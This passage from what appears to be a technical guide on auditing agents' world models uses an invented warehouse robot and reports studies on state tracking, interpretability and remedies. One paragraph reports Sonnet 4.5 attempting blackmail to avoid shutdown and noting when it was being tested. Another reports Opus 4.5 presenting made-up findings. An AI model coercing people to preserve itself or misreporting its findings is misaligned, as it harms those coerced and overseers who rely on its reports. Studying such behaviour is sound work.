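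For the warehouse agent, the auditor could write two logs in which the robot visits the same places in a different order. If both logs end with the robot at the same junction and the pallet in aisle 3, and nothing else relevant differs, the agent should accept the same plans after each. If a third log differs only in the pallet's final position, the agent should reject some of those plans.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues introduced a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and examined how it generalised. A model that had learned the underlying state should tend to use it in the new task too, a tendency they call its inductive bias. In the best-known experiment, they trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately, and then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. Newton's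 law of gravitation determines these forces from the masses and distances. The predicted forces did not follow Newton's law, and the formulas that fitted them best differed between samples of solar systems. The model had apparently learned rules that worked for predicting orbits but not the general law behind them.

A poor result on this test doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information, because further training might have failed to use it. Both studies also relied mainly on transformers trained for one domain, so their scores don't apply to current general-purpose models. The concept swaps in Claude offer some newer evidence of coherence, because replacing France with China consistently changed the answers to several questions. But across countries, months, animals and numbers combined, such swaps worked in only about half of the trials even at double strength, and they tested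 familiar facts rather than a changing situation.

### Whether the record fails before the plan

In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested how well language agents keep track of a changing situation. They used three simulated tasks, which involved moving objects between rooms and containers (StatefulPuzzle), finding a way through locked doors (GraphNav), and calling tools that depend on other tools' results (ToolDAG). They varied the number of facts the agent had to track and the number of conditions linking those facts to its actions.

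The agent made three model calls at each step. A Planner read a structured record of the situation and chose an action. An Updater revised the record after the new observation. The third checked the action but couldn't change anything. The simulator kept the true state, so the researchers could compare it with the agent's record at every step. The "world state" they measured is therefore the agent's written record, not the model's internal activations.

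They defined failure of the record as the first time its average accuracy over several recent steps fell below half, and failure of the action as the first action that was impossible in the true situation. The table covers failed runs near the level of difficulty where success dropped sharply:

| Task | Model | Record failed first | Both at the same step | Action failed first | Accuracy of record, three steps before first invalid action | Accuracy at that action |
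|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 22% | 0% | 84% | 39% |
| StatefulPuzzle | GPT-4o mini | 75% | 24% | 1% | 88% | 44% |
| GraphNav | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 25% | 3% | 81% | 41% |
| GraphNav | GPT-4o mini | 71% | 26% | 3% | 86% | 46% |
| ToolDAG | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 22% | 2% | 79% | 37% |
| ToolDAG | GPT-4o mini | 73% | 25% | 2% | 84% | 42% |

The record typically went wrong two steps before the action did. This is consistent with errors spreading from memory to planning, since the Planner uses the record to choose its actions, but the order alone doesn't establish that the bad record caused the bad action. The percentages also include only failed runs in which both went wrong, so they don't show how often a bad record was harmless.

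The restoration step of the coupling test would be simple here because the record is text. Just before the first invalid action, the harness could replace the agent's record with the true one and check whether the Planner's actions become valid. As a control, it could rewrite the record in the same format without correcting it.

The evidence for a "phase transition" is weaker. In the main experiment, Song and Cai ran StatefulPuzzle 100 times at each of 16 difficulty settings, with a limit of 40 steps. Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with a state size of 5 and never with 20 or more. But accumulating errors can also produce a steep drop. If a task takes 40 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 67% of the tasks. At 95% it finishes 13%, and at 90% only 1.5%. Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle for their main tests partly because a pilot study had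 found a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings. They use "phase transition" only to describe success across the settings they tested and don't claim a physical transition.

A finer search put the critical state size at 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 14.0 for Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models have larger critical sizes, but GPT-4o mini's was larger than that of the bigger GPT-4o. All four models are also old by late 2026 standards. Auditors should treat the critical size as specific to the model, harness and task.

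### Why a written account is not enough

The auditor could ask the agent where the pallet is. The answer is useful evidence, but it may not match the information that determines the agent's route. In the Spanish experiment, the altered model identified the passage as French but continued it in Spanish, because the two outputs depended on different parts of its internal state.

A model may also represent an objection without expressing it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then started the model's answer with the option it had rejected. The lens showed a strong "BUT" right after that option, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for it. In another case, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", but the model ignored the results in its answer and reported findings it had made up. Dehaene and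 Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to the method it had used.

Asking the agent a question can even change the state that the auditor wants to measure. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers for their length. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space while the model was reading the same passage. A question about the pallet might likewise make the warehouse agent retrieve a position that it would have ignored when choosing its route. The auditor should therefore ask the question only in a copy of the run.

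Written reasoning can still be part of how the model works out an answer. Removing the strongest J-space contents harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep internally.

This also makes some internal edits hard to interpret. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The researchers removed J-space directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs before the edit and 3% after, and it attempted blackmail in 0 of 180 runs before and 13 of 180 after. Nanda points out that the edit may have worked partly by changing which words the model wrote, since those words affect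 what it does next, and not only by stopping the model from representing the situation as a test. To separate the two effects, an auditor could apply the same internal edit while keeping the written reasoning fixed, then restore the internal state and change only the text.

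## Reporting the findings and choosing a remedy

The auditor of the warehouse robot now has results from probes, matched interventions, patches, a coupling test and a test of the alarm. Each supports a limited claim, and whoever decides whether the robot may run needs to know how far each claim goes. Wang and colleagues separate four levels of outcome:

| Level | What the evidence concerns | Example for the robot |
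|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the state, the predictions and the stated uncertainty are right | Errors in the predicted distance to the hidden pallet |
| Planning | Whether errors change the cost, ranking or choice of plans | Unsafe routes chosen in replayed drives |
| Behaviour | What happens when the agent acts | Collisions, near misses and smallest clearance |
| Operation | Whether safety lasts through monitoring, intervention and updates | Time from an alarm to a full stop |

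A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. A robot that predicts distances accurately can still rank its routes badly, and a month without collisions doesn't prove that its state represents every hazard. Wang and colleagues separately record how directly a study tests the world model. A low collision count from a working robot is evidence at the behaviour level, but it may be due to the robot's brakes rather than its world model.

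Their template for a claim has four parts: the conditions, including the model's version; the object that changes, such as part of the state or the ranking of plans; the metric and test data; and the deepest level at which someone has demonstrated a consequence. They mark a claim as incomplete if any part is missing, as in "The robot remembers hidden pallets." A complete claim would be "In version 1, on 200 replayed drives, a probe read the hidden pallet's position at the junction to within half a metre 96% of the time; this is a model-level result."

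### Errors that change a decision

Decision-critical errors connect the model level with the planning level. To test for one, Wang and colleagues compare $G(M, z, \mathcal A)$, the list of safety-relevant relations that model $M$ implies for state $z$ and candidate plans $\mathcal A$, such as which plans are allowed and which is safest. For a reference model $M$ and an altered model $M'$,

$$
\mathrm{DCE}(M,M') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G(M,z,\mathcal A) \neq G(M',z,\mathcal A),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
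$$

Suppose the robot predicts a safety cost for two routes and takes the one with the lower cost:

| Prediction | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.35 | A |
| After a small error | 0.33 | 0.31 | B |
| After a larger error | 0.10 | 0.40 | A |

The small error changes the two routes' costs by 0.03 and 0.04 and reverses the choice. The larger error changes them by 0.20 and 0.05 but only widens the gap between them. With a gap of 0.05, errors below 0.025 on each route cannot reverse the choice.

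Whether an error is decision-critical depends on which relation the auditor tests. If a site rule forbade any route with a predicted cost above 0.20, the reference model would allow neither route, but the larger error would make route A look acceptable. That error would therefore be decision-critical too. The auditor therefore has to name the relation, the planner and the horizon.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in a model's transition probabilities can reverse its ranking of two actions, so no error threshold above zero makes a model safe for every comparison. If one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 49%, a model that is right about the first but puts the second at 51% picks the wrong one. The paper also shows that a guarantee for one pair of actions doesn't extend to another pair, even in the same task with the same model.

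Such a reversal may do little harm, though, since the wrong action in this example succeeds only one percentage point less often. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting selection regret, the difference in real value between the best available plan and the one the model selected. If the reference costs in the table are correct, choosing route B adds 0.05 to the cost.

An average can also hide a harmful error. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) points out that rare events add little to a model's total error but can determine whether a plan succeeds. It proposes measuring multi-step error only on the parts of the state that affect the decision. For the robot, these would include the pallet's position but not the colour of the shelving.

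### Assigning a failure to a stage

Wang and colleagues divide an agent's work into six stages and assign a failure to the earliest one at which something relevant to safety went wrong. They record later stages as places the error passed through. After a collision with the pallet, the records might support any of these findings:

| What the records show | Stage |
|---|---|
| The camera image was two seconds old but carried a current time stamp | Data and observations |
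| The images were good and training covered long occlusions, but the state lost the pallet | State and memory |
| The state was right, but the model predicted a clear path | Dynamics and imagination |
| The prediction was right, but the planner ignored the cost of a collision | Evaluation and planning |
| The route was sound, but the wheels responded late | Action and control |
| After an emergency stop, the log kept the planned action instead of the executed one, and an update learned from it | Feedback and update |

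The auditor can't distinguish these cases by the collision alone, and also needs the observations, the internal state, the predicted alternatives, and both the chosen and the executed action. If the records fit a failure at more than one stage, the attribution stays unresolved and the report should list all of those stages. For example, the robot may lose track of the pallet because its training recordings contained few long occlusions, or because its recurrent network failed to learn from the ones they did contain. Retraining the same network on recordings with more long occlusions would help to distinguish these causes.

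An experiment that restores performance can also leave it unclear how a fault affected the agent's actions. Wang and colleagues describe an attack on the images used by a robot planner called LaDi-WM. Restoring only the last image before each action recovered much of the lost performance, although the scores of the imagined futures remained corrupted. But the planner used that image both to generate the action directly and to refine the imagined future, so the fault could have affected the action through either route.

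*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) separates prediction failures from evaluation failures. After a poor choice, the planner chooses again from the same candidates, but scores their real outcomes instead of the predicted ones. If the new choice is close to the best available, the paper counts the original mistake as a prediction failure. Otherwise, the paper calls it an objective failure, meaning that the score favours the wrong outcomes. The predictions may also have been wrong in the second case, so an auditor who follows the earliest-stage rule can't yet rule out a prediction failure.

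### A one-page audit report

The invented results for the robot fit on one page. Two figures are new: the 7% of ordinary predictions that miss by more than half a metre, and the 15% for the baseline that assumes the pallet is still where the robot last saw it.

**System:** version 1 of the world model, route planner and alarm, with one forward camera.

**Query:** distance to the pallet after ten specified actions, with the pallet out of view for at least five steps.

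Under limits set in advance, at most 10% of predictions may miss by more than half a metre on ordinary routes, or by more than a metre on random actions.

| Test | Result | Finding | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet's present position | Probe wrong by more than half a metre in 4% of 200 drives | The state contains the position | Model |
| Prediction, ordinary routes | 7% of 1,000 miss by more than half a metre; baseline 15% | Pass | Model |
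| Prediction, random actions | 30% of 1,000 miss by more than a metre | Fail | Model |
| Driving on or turning off, pallet ahead | Real difference 9 metres, predicted difference 1 metre | Fail, in one pair of runs | Model |
| Two routes, pallet in a side aisle | Real difference 5 centimetres, probe error half a metre | Not interpretable, so not a pass | None |
| Replacing half of $h$ | Estimated time through aisle 3 falls from 104 to 62 seconds | The planner uses the state | Planning |
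| Blanking out the pallet | Unsafe routes rise from 5% to 45%; restoring its position lowers them to 13% | The state carries most of the fault | Planning |
| Alarm | Misses 20% of serious errors on ordinary routes and 80% on random actions | Unreliable on unfamiliar routes | Model |

The side-aisle test stays in the report because leaving it out would hide a gap in the evidence. Counting it as a pass would be worse, since the robot would appear to predict the effects of actions correctly in one of two tests when it actually failed the only interpretable one.

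In Wang and colleagues' form, the main finding is that the share of unsafe routes in version 1 rises by 40 percentage points when the auditor blanks the pallet out of the images in replayed drives. The deepest consequence demonstrated is at the planning level. The auditor can't claim that the robot would collide more often, because no robot drove those routes. The fault is known to start in the observations, because the auditor introduced it there. It is still unclear whether the failure on random actions comes from missing training data or from a transition model that learned badly from adequate data.

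These results would justify barring the planner from using the model to compare routes it rarely takes. They don't justify letting it use the model without restriction on ordinary routes, because the page contains no behaviour-level evidence.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Fault it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | Situations or actions missing from training | Information the sensors never supply | Robot time and a safe place to collect it |
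| Better state estimation | Information that the state loses or confuses | Wrongly predicted effects of actions | Retraining, often with extra sensors |
| Shorter rollouts | Errors that grow with each imagined step | A state that is wrong at the start | Hazards beyond the horizon |
| Physically structured state | Transitions that don't follow the physical scene, or a state nobody can read | Anything outside the chosen variables | Physical measurements for training |
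| Separate monitor | Errors that the agent's own alarm misses | Faults the monitor shares with the agent | Equipment, delay and false alarms |
| Separate representations | One wrong state that misleads several functions | Errors in common data or in messages between modules | More networks and an interface to maintain |

More data may help with the robot's failure on random actions, but broader data don't always help. WAKER, a method cited by Wang and colleagues, collects experience where the model's estimated error is largest, and it made agents more robust across environments. But when Gaggar and colleagues retrained a model on data that covered its workspace evenly, it predicted the effects of changed actions on the cube task less accurately than a model trained on demonstrations. A developer also has to check that any gain comes from the new data and not from longer training. *When Do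 Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* does this by giving models the same 1,500 extra updates with and without the outcomes of newly executed actions.

If the state stops representing the pallet when it is behind the rack, developers can train on longer occlusions or use the ceiling cameras to teach the network where the pallet is. Wang and colleagues describe PIGDreamer, which uses extra information in this way during training and then acts without it. They classify the evidence for it as simulated control, with deployment untested. Developers can also train on deliberately disturbed inputs. Parmar reports that this reduced the amplification of input errors by 59.5% in a small recurrent model, but this is too little evidence to predict the effect on a full agent. If someone moves the pallet where no sensor can see it, even a perfect network can only represent the probability that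 the aisle is blocked.

Shorter rollouts limit how far prediction errors can grow, but they can make a blocked aisle look clear. If the robot would reach the pallet after 12 steps and the rollout ends after eight, the planner can't distinguish a blocked aisle 3 from a clear one. Shortening the rollout also doesn't correct a state in which the chance of a blockage is already 10% at the first step.

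A remedy can improve the measurement that prompted it without improving the agent. Min and colleagues kept LeWorldModel's encoder fixed and retrained its prediction modules with six different objectives on four tasks, using three random seeds for each. Some objectives made the predicted differences between actions more accurate. But when they tested three of the objectives in closed-loop control, they couldn't confirm that either of the new ones beat ordinary training with the same budget. In another comparison, removing the term that prevents collapse cut prediction error by four orders of magnitude, but success fell on every task. After a repair, developers should therefore repeat the planning and behaviour tests as well as the test that exposed the fault.

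### Physically interpretable states

Peper and colleagues call a world model physically interpretable if some mapping $v$ translates its internal state into physical variables and the model's predictions, once translated, follow the real physics. Their formula leaves out actions. With an action $a$ added, and with $\hat{\mathbf f}$ and $\mathbf f$ again standing for the learned and true transitions, the condition is

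$$
v(\hat{\mathbf f}(z,a)) = \mathbf f(v(z),a).
$$

If the state translates to "pallet 8 metres ahead" and the robot drives 5 metres towards it, the predicted state must translate to "pallet 3 metres ahead". The robot in the audit report fails this condition even though a probe can read the pallet's current position. A model can satisfy the condition and still represent the world incorrectly. If the encoder misses the pallet, for example, the model can meet the condition while predicting a drive through an empty aisle. An interpretable state makes that error easier to find but doesn't prevent it.

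Engineers can build such a model from explicit physical variables, such as positions, speeds, masses and friction. *From World Models to World Action Models*, a 2026 robotics tutorial, describes the usual procedure, in which engineers reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, adjust a simulator until it reproduces real interactions, and then predict with physical equations. This takes considerable work for each scene, and the equations for a pallet don't predict whether a worker will move it.

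Developers can instead keep a learned state and use physical measurements during training. *JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this, starting from LeWorldModel. The simplest adds a loss that trains the encoder to make the physical state easy to read from each image's representation. The paper's own method adds a second encoder that receives the objects' physical positions and shapes. A shared transition model must predict the next representations from both encoders, given either the images or the physical description. Developers discard the second encoder after training, so the robot needs only its camera.

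They trained each version with three random seeds on 22 simulated combinations of objects and tasks, then tested control in 300 situations per seed. To measure drift, they froze the encoder, trained a new transition model and compared its errors with those of assuming that nothing changes:

| Training | Object position, $R^2$ | Relative drift | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6% |
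| Extra loss for reading the physical state | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7% |
| Prediction across images and physical states | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2% |

A developer who chose a remedy by its probe score would have picked the one that barely affected success. The method that greatly improved success left the probe score unchanged and made the transitions easier to predict.

The benefit varied by task. In separate single-task tests, success rose from 74.7% to 94.8% on Two-Room and from 64.9% to 78.7% on the block task, but changed by less than one percentage point on Push-T and Reacher. The method also needs physical records that match the images. When Wen and colleagues paired each video with the physical record of a different run, success on the combined tasks fell to 3.6%, far below the rate from training on images alone. They tested only in simulation with rigid objects, where exact records are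 freely available. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) also supervises both individual states and the changes between them, and reports better planning and policy learning than other latent world models.

Adding structure can reduce accuracy. Peper and colleagues replaced one image decoder with three smaller ones, each producing part of the image, to make formal verification easier. This cut the number of parameters by 28% on Cart Pole and 78% on Lunar Lander, two simple simulated tasks, but raised the reconstruction error by 81% and 63%. The smaller decoders also received the exact physical state while the original received a learned one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the decoder.

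### When separation moves the fault to an interface

A separate monitor helps only if it has independent information and enough time to act. If the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and starts braking two seconds after an alarm, it covers 3 metres before it begins to slow down, so the alarm comes too late if the pallet is 2 metres ahead. Wang and colleagues therefore test detection and recovery as separate outcomes.

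Giving perception and planning separate representations removes the single state whose errors affect both. But if the planner's only source of information about the pallet is a message from the perception module, a missed pallet will still lead to a wrong route. The error now reaches the planner through the message instead of the shared state.

The message can also introduce errors. Suppose the detector correctly places the pallet 15 metres ahead, but the planner's map has the robot's heading wrong by two degrees. The pallet then appears about half a metre to one side of its true position, which may make a blocked passage look clear. If the detector updates the map only every five seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second can travel five metres on old information. Testing each module on correct inputs would find neither fault. To find them, the auditor has to compare the pallet's position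 in both modules at the same moment and in the same coordinates.

Splitting the shared state is more promising when each module has its own evidence about the pallet and the robot stops if the modules disagree. The support for splitting comes mainly from redundant software and arguments about design. Until someone compares the robot with an otherwise similar one that has separate states, a developer who can repair the shared state has little reason to assume that splitting it would be safer.

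### Changes that require a new audit

Wang and colleagues treat the whole deployed combination as the object of a safety claim, including the model's weights, stored memory, planner, controller and alarm thresholds. A change to one part can invalidate evidence about another:

| Change | What the auditor must repeat |
|---|---|
| Encoder, or the network that writes $h$ | Every test, starting with new probes, because the entries of the state may have changed meaning |
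| Transition model, with the encoder and memory unchanged | Matched interventions, route rankings, the coupling test and the alarm test |
| Reward or cost predictor | Route rankings and the search for errors that mask one another |
| Actor or route planner | Tests of what the agent uses, the coupling test, and predictions on any routes it now takes |
| Camera, control software or processing speed | Tests of timing and of every function that uses the affected input |
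| Alarm threshold | Missed errors, false alarms and stopping time |

In a Dreamer-type agent, the sequence model both predicts future states and writes the memory vector, so changing it requires a full audit. Retraining the same design with a new random seed also requires one, since Vakalis's audit gave different results for models that differed only in their seed. New conditions, such as rearranged racks or a different kind of pallet, can also take the robot outside the range of conditions the original audit covered, even if no one has changed its software.

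For each update, Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on a fixed set of earlier cases and on newly discovered hazards, with pass limits set beforehand. The new version can then run in shadow mode, making predictions from live observations without controlling the robot. Developers should keep the previous version ready, but restoring only its weights isn't enough, because the old weights could then run with the new alarm threshold, a combination nobody has audited. Wang and colleagues found little direct evidence on how safety holds up over repeated updates, so the blanked-pallet test should stay in the fixed set even after a repair has passed it.
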